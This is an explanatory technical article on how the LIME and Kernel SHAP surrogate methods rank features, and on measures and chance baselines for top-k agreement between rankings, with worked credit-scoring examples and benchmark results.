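# How surrogate explanations rank minor features: measuring agreement on the top k

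## Local surrogates and the rankings they produce

A local surrogate is a simple model, usually a linear one, that an analyst fits to the outputs of a more complex model around a single input. The analyst then reads its coefficients as an explanation of the output for that input, treating the features with the largest coefficients as the most important. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Kernel SHAP (from SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). These explanations often identify the leading feature correctly but put the weaker ones in the wrong order.

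### Why explain a single prediction

A neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees can predict well even when nobody can tell from its parameters what a given prediction was based on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. When they explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which couldn't be seen from its accuracy alone.

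Such an explanation is usually a list of feature importances. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a feature-attribution method as one that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d numbers, which divide the credit or blame for the prediction among the features.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses "local" for explanations of one prediction, such as a single patient's diagnosis, and "global" for explanations of a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. A feature's local and global importance can differ without either being wrong. Income may be the most important feature in a lender's model overall but hardly matter for an applicant whose income is average.

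### How LIME fits its surrogate

A lender might use a model that scores applicants on six features: income, existing debt, years in the current job, savings, age of the oldest bank account and number of open credit lines. The lender turns one applicant down, and she wants to know why.

LIME's default procedure for tables, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in detail, starts by simplifying the features. It cuts each numeric feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so each bin holds about a quarter of the people. The applicant's income might fall in the lowest bin, for example. The surrogate then works with six yes/no variables of the form "income is in the same bin as hers".

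LIME then generates the perturbed inputs, 5,000 by default. For each artificial applicant, it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from a truncated bell curve, using the mean and spread of the training data in that bin. It draws each feature separately, so the samples lose any correlation between income and savings in the real data. The samples also don't cluster around the applicant. With four equally likely bins per feature, an artificial applicant shares her bin on an average of only 1.5 of the six features. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* calls this sampling method problematic but notes one benefit, which is that widely spread samples are more likely to include some with a different prediction for the surrogate to learn from.

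LIME then runs the lender's model on all 5,000 artificial applicants and records the outputs. It uses nothing else from the model, so it works on any model.

Closeness enters through weights. If an artificial applicant differs from the real one in the bins of m features, LIME gives that sample the weight

exp(−m / 2ν²)

where ν is the bandwidth, a setting that controls how fast the weight falls off. According to LIME's documentation, the default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For six features, a sample that matches the applicant on every bin has weight 1, a sample with one mismatch has weight 0.86, and a sample with no match at all still has 0.41. "Local" is a fairly loose word under these settings, and the bandwidth has its own effect on which weak features survive.

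With samples, outputs and weights in hand, LIME fits a linear model by weighted ridge regression. It looks for the coefficients that minimise

sum over samples of [weight × (model output − surrogate output)²] + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

The second term is the ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. λ is 1 by default. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that with 5,000 samples, a penalty this small gives practically the same result as ordinary weighted least squares, and that the shrinkage becomes visible only once λ is about as large as the number of samples.

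They also worked out what the coefficients mean. When the bandwidth is very large and there are many samples, the coefficient for income equals the model's average output for artificial applicants in the applicant's own income bin, minus its average output for those in the other three bins. LIME also passes a basic sanity test, at least with many samples and no feature selection. When the model being explained is itself linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

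The last step is the report. LIME sorts the features by the absolute size of their coefficients and by default returns at most ten.

For text, the procedure is much the same, with words in place of table columns. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) describe in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, LIME makes each perturbed document by drawing a random number, picking that many distinct words from the original, and deleting every occurrence of them. There are no bins, since a word is either present or absent. LIME gives the most weight to samples with few deletions.

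### How Kernel SHAP fits its surrogate

Kernel SHAP also fits a weighted linear regression to perturbed inputs, but it builds and weights them differently. Each sample is a coalition, the term in cooperative game theory for a group of players, here the features. Features present in a coalition keep the applicant's values, and the others are absent.

A credit model can't run with missing values, so the method takes them from a background sample, a set of rows that usually comes from the training data. For each coalition, it fills in the absent features from every background row in turn, runs the model each time and averages the outputs. SHAP's documentation allows the whole training set as background for small problems and suggests a clustered summary or a single reference row for larger ones. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use 100 rows in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a size they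 describe as common in the official tutorials.

Importances are measured relative to the background sample, so the choice of sample can change them a great deal. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's importance is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose the lender's model is linear and adds 0.04 points for each thousand dollars of income, and the applicant earns $30,000. Against a background with an average income of $90,000, income contributes 0.04 × (30 − 90) = −2.4 points. For the same model and applicant, income contributes only −0.2 points against a background of previously rejected applicants who average $35,000.

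Once it has an average output for each coalition, Kernel SHAP fits a linear surrogate to them. The surrogate's output is a constant plus the coefficients of whichever features are present. For M features, a coalition with s of them present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of different coalitions of that size. With six features this comes to 0.167 for coalitions with one feature present or one absent, 0.042 for those with two present or two absent, and 0.028 for those split down the middle. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and the full one. In practice this means that the surrogate must reproduce two outputs exactly: the average over the background when every feature is absent, and the real prediction when every feature is present. The coefficients therefore add up to the gap between the two.

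Lundberg and Lee derived these weights and proved that using them, with no penalty term, makes the regression coefficients equal the features' Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

The software can evaluate all 64 coalitions of six features, but thirty features have more than a billion, of which it evaluates 2,108 by default. Since version 0.47.0, the library has also kept only ten features by default, so most features in a wide table get a score of zero.

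LIME and Kernel SHAP can therefore rank the same features differently even when both are computed correctly. LIME's weights only fall as a sample moves away from the applicant, while Kernel SHAP's weights fall and then rise. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) treats the weighting and the coefficients as parts of one least squares problem, in which different weighting functions lead to different best-fitting coefficients. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that switching from LIME's kernel to the Shapley kernel significantly changes how a non-linear effect is divided among the features.

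### From coefficients to a ranking

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's outputs near the explained input. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement for an explanation. LIME's regression optimises local fidelity directly by minimising the weighted squared error, and the software returns an R² value with each explanation. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces all the variation in the model's outputs across the weighted samples.

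Kernel SHAP's surrogate exactly matches the model at the explained input, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. This fixes the sum of the coefficients, but there are many ways to divide that sum among the features. Neither regression includes a term for the order of the features, which the reader gets by sorting the coefficients afterwards.

The ranking orders features by the absolute value of their coefficients, largest first, so a feature that counted heavily in the applicant's favour ranks as high as one that counted equally heavily against her. Hwang and colleagues note that people typically read explanations in this form, as ranked lists of the features that mattered most.

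Some predictions have a dominant feature, one whose importance is several times that of any other. Molnar gives a clear example from a spam filter for YouTube comments, using the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". In the perturbed versions Molnar prints, the spam probability is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is removed. LIME gives "channel!" a coefficient of 6.18 and "visit" a coefficient of zero.

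Ranking is easy in that case because "visit" makes no difference to the prediction. It is harder with minor features, which affect the prediction but far less than the dominant feature does. To tell whether a surrogate has ordered them correctly, a researcher needs reference importances to score its ranking against. The known weights of a linear model are one source.

The rejected applicant's case might look like this. The figures are invented. Both columns of numbers use the same scale, and negative values count against her.

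| Feature | Reference importance | Reference rank | Surrogate coefficient | Surrogate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2.40 | 1 | −2.10 | 1 |
| Existing debt | −0.40 | 2 | −0.30 | 4 |
| Years in current job | +0.35 | 3 | +0.26 | 5 |
| Savings | −0.31 | 4 | −0.38 | 2 |
| Age of oldest account | +0.27 | 5 | +0.19 | 6 |
| Open credit lines | −0.22 | 6 | −0.33 | 3 |

Both rankings put income first and disagree on every position below it. The surrogate's largest error, 0.30, is on income, but it doesn't change income's rank because income is 2.00 ahead of the next feature. The errors on the other five features are all 0.11 or smaller, but those features are only 0.04 or 0.05 apart, so small errors are enough to change all their positions.

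When no feature has such a lead, even the top-ranked feature can change between runs. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on one high-confidence loan refusal from the German Credit dataset, using the same trained model both times. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings status, checking account status and credit history in the second.

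A rejected applicant may well act on a list like this. If the woman in the table can't raise her income, she would focus on her debts going by the reference importances, but on her savings going by the surrogate.

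## How agreement on the top k features is calculated

The rejected applicant's two lists agreed on income but on no feature ranked below it. To judge how much that matters, or whether another explanation did better, a researcher has to express the agreement between two rankings as a number. There are at least nine measures for this, and the same pair of rankings can score well on one and worse than random on another.

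### What data scientists compare

Krishna, Han and colleagues introduced six of the nine measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They first held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. The participants worked at three American companies in technology and financial services, had at least a year's experience, and used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of the 25 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

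Twenty-one of the 25 participants (84%) called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" they relied on, and they typically looked at the first 5 to 10. Nineteen (76%) also checked whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. Eighteen (72%) paid close attention to the order of the top features, and 16 (64%) to the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. Almost nobody compared the importance values, and 24 participants said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns Shapley values.

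The six measures closely match these answers. They compare which features are near the top, their order and their signs, but not their sizes. The 25 people who answered were recruited through explainability groups and mailing lists. This is a small and specialised sample, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Their habit of reading 5 to 10 features matters more here, because it means they read well past a dominant feature and into the minor ones.

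Krishna and colleagues wrote their formulas to compare two explanation methods, neither of which is treated as correct. Because the formulas are symmetric, they work just as well when one of the rankings comes from reference importances.

### A six-feature example

The figures below are invented, and the scores are calculated from them, not taken from published results. The example model has six features, one of which is dominant.

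| Feature | Reference importance | Reference rank | Surrogate coefficient | Surrogate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| B | 0.08 | 2 | 0.05 | 4 |
| C | 0.07 | 3 | 0.04 | 5 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 0.01 | 6 |
| E | 0.03 | 5 | 0.07 | 2 |
| F | 0.02 | 6 | 0.06 | 3 |

Every surrogate coefficient is within 0.04 of the reference. The reference order is A, B, C, D, E, F and the surrogate's is A, E, F, B, C, D.

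### Measures that count shared features

Top-one agreement is the share of explained inputs for which the surrogate and the reference rank the same feature first, regardless of how they rank the others. For a single input it is either 1 or 0, and here it is 1.

Feature agreement extends the comparison to the top-k sets:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k sets) / k

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to hold the same position in both rankings:

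rank agreement = (number of features in both top-k sets at the same position) / k

The table works through both for every k. Its last column gives the Jaccard score, another common way to compare two sets.

| k | Reference top k | Surrogate top k | Shared features | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | A, E | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
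| 3 | A, B, C | A, E, F | A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A, E, F, B | A, B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | A, E, F, B, C | A, B, C, E | 4/5 | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| 6 | all six | all six | all six | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |

If two rankings have the same first feature, feature agreement and rank agreement are both at least 1/k, which is one half at k = 2. Feature agreement is always 1 when k equals the number of features, because both sets then contain every feature. The rise from 1/3 to 1 in the table therefore doesn't mean that the surrogate is better on lower-ranked features.

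Feature agreement does not depend on the order of features within the top k. Rank agreement has the opposite weakness, because a near miss scores no better than a feature in completely the wrong place. If a surrogate ranks the six features A, F, B, C, D, E, its only mistake is putting F second instead of last. But this pushes B, C, D and E down one place each, so rank agreement is 1/k for every k, as in the table.

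Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for being close:

weighted rank agreement = (1/k) × sum over shared features of [1 − (difference in rank) / k]

At k = 5 in the worked example, A gets full credit, B and C get 0.6 each, and E gets 0.4. Dividing the total of 2.6 by 5 gives a score of 0.52, compared with 0.20 for plain rank agreement.

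Two further measures bring in direction:

sign agreement = (number of features in both top-k sets with the same sign) / k

signed rank agreement = (number of features in both top-k sets with the same sign and the same position) / k

All the values in the example are positive, so sign agreement equals feature agreement. If B's surrogate coefficient were −0.05 instead of 0.05, the ranking by absolute value wouldn't change and feature agreement at k = 4 would still be 1/2, but sign agreement would drop to 1/4. Sign agreement doesn't depend on the order of features within the top k. Signed rank agreement is the strictest of the four top-k measures that Krishna and colleagues define, and it too counts a feature ranked one place off as a mismatch.

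The Jaccard score divides the number of shared features by the number of different features in the two sets together. If the two top-k sets share m features, they contain 2k − m different features between them, so

top-k Jaccard = m / (2k − m)

Hwang and colleagues use one minus the Jaccard score as a distance. At any given k, Jaccard and feature agreement rank individual comparisons in the same order, since both depend only on m. Their averages can still rank surrogates differently. Suppose k is 4 and one surrogate shares two features with the reference on every input, while another shares all four on half of the inputs and none on the rest. Feature agreement averages 0.50 for both, but Jaccard averages 0.33 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Neither measure accounts for the order or sign of the features.

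### Measures that compare whole rankings

Krishna and colleagues meant their other two measures for a set of features that the user picks, though in their experiments on tables they used every feature. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. With n features and no ties,

Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n(n² − 1)]

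In the example, the differences in rank are 0 for A, 2 for each of B, C and D, and 3 for each of E and F. Their squares sum to 30, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 180/210 = 0.14. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability*, prove that rho is the natural measure of a ranking's stability when an analyst combines several rankings by averaging the ranks.

The second is pairwise rank agreement:

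pairwise rank agreement = (number of feature pairs in the same relative order) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Six features make 15 pairs. The two rankings agree on the five pairs that include A, on the three pairs among B, C and D, and on the pair E and F. They disagree on the other six, so the score is 9/15 = 0.60.

Both measures treat every position alike. Swapping the last two features lowers both scores as much as swapping the first two, although readers are far more likely to notice a swap at the top. The dominant feature, A, also raises both scores. Without it, Spearman's correlation falls from 0.14 to −0.50 and pairwise rank agreement from 0.60 to 0.40.

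Ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the importances themselves and gives a very different result. It is 0.99 for the example, almost entirely because A's value is so much larger than the rest. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) found the same difference between Pearson and rank correlation in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, while training neural networks whose explanations agree better across methods. They show one pair of explanations with a Pearson correlation of 1 and clearly different rankings. In another pair, each feature has the same magnitude in both explanations, so the Spearman correlation on the absolute values is 1.00, but the Pearson correlation is −0.83. They included both correlations in their training objective. Cosine similarity, like Pearson correlation, depends mostly on the largest values.

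Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a compromise between looking only at the top and looking at everything. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and may share only some of their items. RBO is a weighted average of feature agreement at every depth:

RBO = (1 − p) × [A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …]

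Here A₁ is feature agreement at k = 1, A₂ is feature agreement at k = 2, and so on. The persistence p, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights fall. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few ranks. Importance rankings are finite, so Hwang and colleagues stop the sum at d, the number of features, and add pᵈ, which is equivalent to scoring all later depths as perfect agreement. They set p to 1 − 1/d.

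For the six-feature example, p is 5/6 and RBO is 0.79, even though the surrogate misplaces every feature but one. About 0.40 of that score comes from depth 6 and beyond, where agreement is always perfect because both rankings include all six features. RBO doesn't depend on the signs or sizes of the importances.

None of the ranking measures accounts for how much the swapped features differ in importance. Swapping B and C, which differ by 0.01, counts as much as swapping A and B, which differ by 0.52, unless the measure gives more weight to the top ranks. Scores that weight features by importance are meant to fix this.

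### The score of a random ranking

A feature agreement of 0.80 at k = 5 is high for a model with a hundred features but is the lowest possible score for a model with six. With six features, each top-five set leaves out only one, so any two sets share at least four. To judge a score, a reader needs to know the chance level, which is the average agreement that a random ranking would reach.

For feature agreement the chance level is easy to derive. A random ranking of d features puts any given feature among its first k with probability k/d. The reference's top-k set contains k features, so the expected number of shared features is k × k/d. Dividing by k gives

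chance level = k/d

This baseline is too easy for a surrogate that reliably finds the dominant feature, because most random rankings would miss it. A fairer comparison is with a ranking that has the right feature first and all the others in random order. The formula for this second baseline is original arithmetic, like the example, and follows the same steps. One feature is already shared. The reference's top-k set has k − 1 other features, and each of them gets one of the k − 1 remaining places with probability (k − 1)/(d − 1). The expected number of shared features is therefore 1 + (k − 1)²/(d − 1), which gives

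chance level with the first feature shared = [1 + (k − 1)²/(d − 1)] / k

| k | Feature agreement in the example | Chance level | Chance level with A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At k = 2, the example's feature agreement is above the ordinary chance level, but only because of A. At every k from 2 to 5, it is below the second baseline and is the lowest possible for any ranking that starts with A.

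This doesn't show that the surrogate is worse than random, because chance levels are averages and a single input is little evidence. Of the 120 possible orders of the five minor features, 20 produce this same curve, so a random order would do this badly one time in six. If the surrogate averaged below the second baseline over hundreds of inputs, that would be stronger evidence.

The second baseline starts at 1, falls until k is near the square root of d, and then climbs back to 1. With 20 features, it is about 0.37 at k = 4 and k = 5, and 0.53 at k = 10. An agreement curve (feature agreement or rank agreement plotted against k) with this shape is easy to misinterpret. It is the expected result for a surrogate that provides no information beyond the leading feature.

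Rank agreement has a flat chance level of 1/d, because a random ranking puts the right feature in any given position with probability 1/d. If the first feature is shared, the level becomes [1 + (k − 1)/(d − 1)]/k, which falls steadily as k grows. The same reasoning gives baselines for the measures that compare whole rankings:

| Measure, all six features | Example | Random ranking | Random ranking with A first |
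|---|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| RBO with p = 5/6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

On three of the four measures, the surrogate looks better than random until we account for A's contribution. The RBO row is probably the most useful warning, because a completely random ranking of six features averages 0.67.

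An analyst can build the correction into the score by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the most that anyone could gain over it:

corrected agreement = (feature agreement − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

A perfect match scores 1, and random rankings score 0 on average. In the example at k = 2, the corrected score is 0.25 with the ordinary chance level and −0.25 with the second one. At k = d the formula becomes 0/0, which is appropriate because feature agreement carries no information there. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* also corrects the size of the overlap for chance, to compare the sets of features that a selection procedure picks on repeated runs. Hwang and colleagues instead build their baseline from randomized rankings that stay close to a common order.

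### Tied features

All these formulas assume that every feature has its own rank, but exact ties are common in practice, mostly at zero. A linear model may give some features zero weight, and SHAP's default ten-feature limit adds many more zeros when the table has many columns.

Schwarzschild and colleagues handle ties in Spearman's correlation in the usual way, by giving tied features the average of the ranks they would have had in an arbitrary order. Two features tied for third and fourth place, for example, both get 3.5. The top-k measures need a different rule, because a cut at k can fall in the middle of a tied group.

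When features tie, sorting software still puts them in an order, often without the analyst noticing. Hwang and colleagues report that their Jaccard and RBO scores use the order produced by NumPy's default sort. Their separate check on the top feature selects the tied feature that comes first in index order, so the same tie can be broken differently within one analysis.

Breaking ties in a fixed order can also inflate agreement. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) found that breaking ties by document ID put tied search results in the same order in both rankings, which raised RBO. Using document ID instead of random order changed the score enough to show at two decimal places in 10% of comparisons of real search rankings and 66% of comparisons of synthetic ones. Breaking ties by column order would have the same effect on feature rankings.

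Suppose a linear model has 20 features and gives 15 of them a weight of zero, and the surrogate also gives those 15 a coefficient of zero. At k = 10, each top-k set must include five of the tied features. If the software breaks ties by column order, it adds the same five to both sets, and feature agreement is 1 even though half of the shared features were chosen only by their position in the table.

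Corsi and Urbano describe three ways to handle ties:

- If the tied items really are equal, they all take the top rank of their group. A top-k set can then have more than k members, and agreement is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined size of the two sets.
- If a tie means that the true order is unknown and one ranking is a reference, agreement is the average over all possible ways of breaking the ties.
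- If the order is unknown and neither ranking is a reference, the score includes a correction for the information lost to ties.

The second of these doesn't require listing every possible order. For a group of tied features in positions t to b, with the cut at k inside the group, each feature counts as (k − t + 1)/(b − t + 1) of a top-k member. In the 20-feature case, that is 5/15, or one third. The 15 tied features then contribute 15 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1.67 shared features on average, and feature agreement is (5 + 1.67)/10 = 0.67. Treating the zeros as truly equal gives an agreement of 1 instead.

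When the weights are known to be zero, the second answer seems better, because the features really are equal and the surrogate has made no mistake. Stopping at k = 5 would be simpler still, since the reference has no ranking beyond that point.

### How many features to count

Most studies fix k in advance, but the value varies. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list some earlier choices. Jesus and colleagues used six features in a fraud-analysis task. Bastings and colleagues used one and two, because they were looking for specific shortcuts they had planted in the data. Krishna and colleagues used 11 words for news articles, a quarter of the average text length.

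The same k can give very different chance levels, depending on how many features a dataset has. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that has seven features. The chance level there is 5/7, or 0.71, and no pair of rankings can score below 0.60. For the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, the chance level at k = 5 is only 0.25. A feature agreement of 0.70 would therefore be unremarkable for COMPAS but strong for German Credit.

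Text adds a further complication because the number of features varies between sentences. Kamp and colleagues worked with sentence pairs of 5 to 113 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an average of 21. At k = 4, the chance level is 0.80 for the shortest pair and below 0.04 for the longest. They note that agreement generally rises as k approaches the number of tokens, and that a fixed k can exclude a token that scores almost the same as the last one included.

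A threshold on importance isn't a safe alternative. Camburu and colleagues counted every token with an importance above 0.1, but Kamp and colleagues note that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so fewer tokens pass a fixed threshold. In the six-feature example, only A would pass the 0.1 threshold.

Kamp and colleagues propose setting k separately for each method and each input. Their rule selects tokens that score higher than both of their neighbours and higher than the sentence average. It selected 4.5 tokens on average for one variant of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, a method based on the model's gradients. Human annotators had highlighted about four. For Integrated Gradients and one other gradient method, the rule produced higher agreement than small fixed values of k, but not higher than fixed values above 5.

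The rule doesn't apply to tables, because their columns have no natural order and so no meaningful neighbours. It can also produce two sets of different sizes. Feature agreement then has no single k to divide by, but the Jaccard score can still be calculated.

They use their own measure, agreement@k, so their scores also need to be read with care. For each token that at least one method selected, the measure takes the fraction of methods that selected it, then averages these fractions. For two methods that share m tokens, the score is k/(2k − m), which is 0.5 even when they share none. The example's feature agreement of 0.33 at k = 3 would be 0.60 on this scale.

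For tables, the safest choice is to report the whole agreement curve next to its chance level. If a study can report only one k, a value between 5 and 10 matches the number of features the interviewed data scientists read, provided the model has many more features than that.

### Averaging over inputs

Each score so far is for one explained input, but published figures are usually averages. Krishna and colleagues averaged each measure over their test data, 1,198 inputs for COMPAS and 200 for German Credit. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over the test data and then over several training runs. Top-one agreement is also an average, the mean feature agreement at k = 1.

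Very different patterns can produce the same average. A mean feature agreement of 0.50 at k = 2 could mean that the surrogate finds the dominant feature every time and never the second one, or that it gets both features right on half of the inputs and neither on the other half. Top-one agreement distinguishes these cases because it would be 100% in the first and 50% in the second. For rankings with more features, distinguishing such patterns requires the full distribution of scores, which Krishna and colleagues plot alongside some of their averages.

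The baseline must also be averaged over inputs, because the chance level depends on whether the surrogate and reference agree on the first feature. With six features and k = 3, it is 0.60 for inputs where they agree and 0.48 for the rest. If they agree on 80% of inputs, the baseline for the average is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.48, or about 0.58. When inputs differ in length, as sentences do, the chance level must be calculated for each one before averaging.

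Hwang and colleagues explained each input five times, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare per input. They report the percentage of pairs, across all inputs, whose distance exceeds a threshold. This shows how often rankings differ by more than the threshold, but not by how much. The ten pairs for an input aren't independent because they come from only five runs, so an error bar that treated them as ten separate measurements would probably be too narrow.

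## Which importances the surrogate is compared with

A low agreement score can come from a poor surrogate, an unreliable reference, or a reference that measures a different quantity from the one the surrogate estimates. Researchers have used three kinds of reference: the known weights of a simple model, the complex model's attributions under the same explanation method, and a language model's own statement of what drove its choice.

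### Known weights

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can rank the features by these weights, which makes the model a convenient test case. For the *OpenXAI* benchmark, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression on each of eight tabular datasets and explained its predictions for the first 1,000 test inputs. They compared every explanation with the regression's weights, using the six measures from Krishna and colleagues.

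One of the datasets, HELOC, covers 9,871 homeowners who applied for a line of credit against their homes. It has 23 features, and the model predicts whether each applicant will repay within two years. These are the HELOC scores for four of the six methods and for a baseline that gives every feature a random importance:

| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Pairwise rank agreement | Spearman correlation |
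|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.599 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.603 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

Vanilla Gradients takes the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. In a logistic regression, those slopes are the coefficients multiplied by a common factor, so this method necessarily gets a perfect score. LIME scores close to perfect on feature agreement but falls further short on rank agreement. SHAP scores barely above the random baseline on feature agreement and below it on rank agreement.

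These scores are hard to interpret without knowing which values of k they cover. In their appendix, Agarwal and colleagues write that they computed the top-k measures for all possible values of k and took the area under the resulting curve. The random baseline's reported score of 0.149 doesn't fit that description, because the chance level, k/d, averages 0.52 over every k from 1 to 23. Averaging k/d over k = 1 to 6 gives 0.152, close to the reported score.

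Six is a quarter of 23, rounded up. The same rule fits the other datasets, as the table shows. The expected scores were calculated for this report, and the rest come from Agarwal and colleagues.

| Dataset | Features | Quarter of features, rounded up | Random, expected | Random, reported | LIME feature agreement | LIME rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 | 2 | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
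| Pima Indians Diabetes | 8 | 2 | 0.188 | 0.154 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Adult Income | 13 | 4 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.924 | 0.875 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 15 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.971 | 0.951 |
| Synthetic data | 20 | 5 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.822 | 0.433 |
| HELOC | 23 | 6 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| German Credit | 60 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.971 | 0.837 |

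German Credit has 60 features here because the benchmark splits each categorical feature into several yes/no columns. The largest mismatch is on the Pima data, where the random score also has a fairly large standard error of 0.02. The appendix describes a setting that makes k a fraction of the number of features, rounded up, so the published scores very probably average over the top quarter of the ranking.

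If so, LIME's 0.910 on HELOC covers only the six largest coefficients. LIME usually finds them, and it puts about three quarters of the shared features in exactly the right position. The order of the other 17 features affects only the two whole-ranking measures. The table also suggests that order gets harder to recover as k grows. LIME's rank agreement is within 0.05 of its feature agreement on the five datasets where k is at most 4, and 0.13 to 0.39 lower on the other three. The datasets and models also differ, so k may not be the only reason.

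### Sensitivity and contribution

SHAP's score of 0.195 comes from comparing Shapley values with coefficients, which measure different things, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that SHAP failed badly. A Shapley value measures contribution, which is how much the feature's actual value moves the output away from a background, while a coefficient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes by one unit.

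Suppose a lender's model computes a score of 5 × savings + 2 × income, with both features scaled so that 0 is the lowest value in the training data and 1 is the highest. A few people have enormous savings, so nearly everyone else's scaled savings are close to 0.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Background average | Contribution against the average | Contribution against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
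| Savings | 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Income | 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +1.00 | +1.80 |

Savings has the larger weight, so an extra 0.10 of savings would raise the applicant's score by 0.50 points, while an extra 0.10 of income would raise it by only 0.20. But her income is the reason her score of 2.30 is 0.75 above the average of 1.55. Her savings are slightly below average and lower her score a little.

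The two rankings are exact opposites, with a top-one agreement of 0 and a Spearman correlation of −1. Both are correct, because one ranks features by how much changing them would change her score, and the other by how much they contributed to it.

The ranking by contribution also varies between applicants, unlike the ranking by weight. Someone with an average income and savings of 0.60 gets 2.25 points from savings and nothing from income. A benchmark that uses coefficients as its reference therefore compares 1,000 individual explanations with the same list.

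Weights also depend on units. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars divides its weight by 1,000 but leaves its contribution unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues scaled every feature from 0 to 1, as in the example, so each of their coefficients measures the effect of raising a feature from its lowest training value to its highest.

Their results fit this explanation well. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which for a linear model gives the feature's contribution against a background of zeros. It does no random sampling, yet it scores almost the same as SHAP on every measure in the HELOC table. So although SHAP used only 500 samples for 23 features, sampling noise can't be the main cause of its low score.

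The signs also support a background of zeros. On HELOC, SHAP's sign agreement equals its feature agreement, so every top feature that SHAP and the coefficients share has the same sign in both. A background of zeros would produce this because no scaled value in the training data is negative. With an average background, every feature with a below-average value would have the opposite sign from its coefficient.

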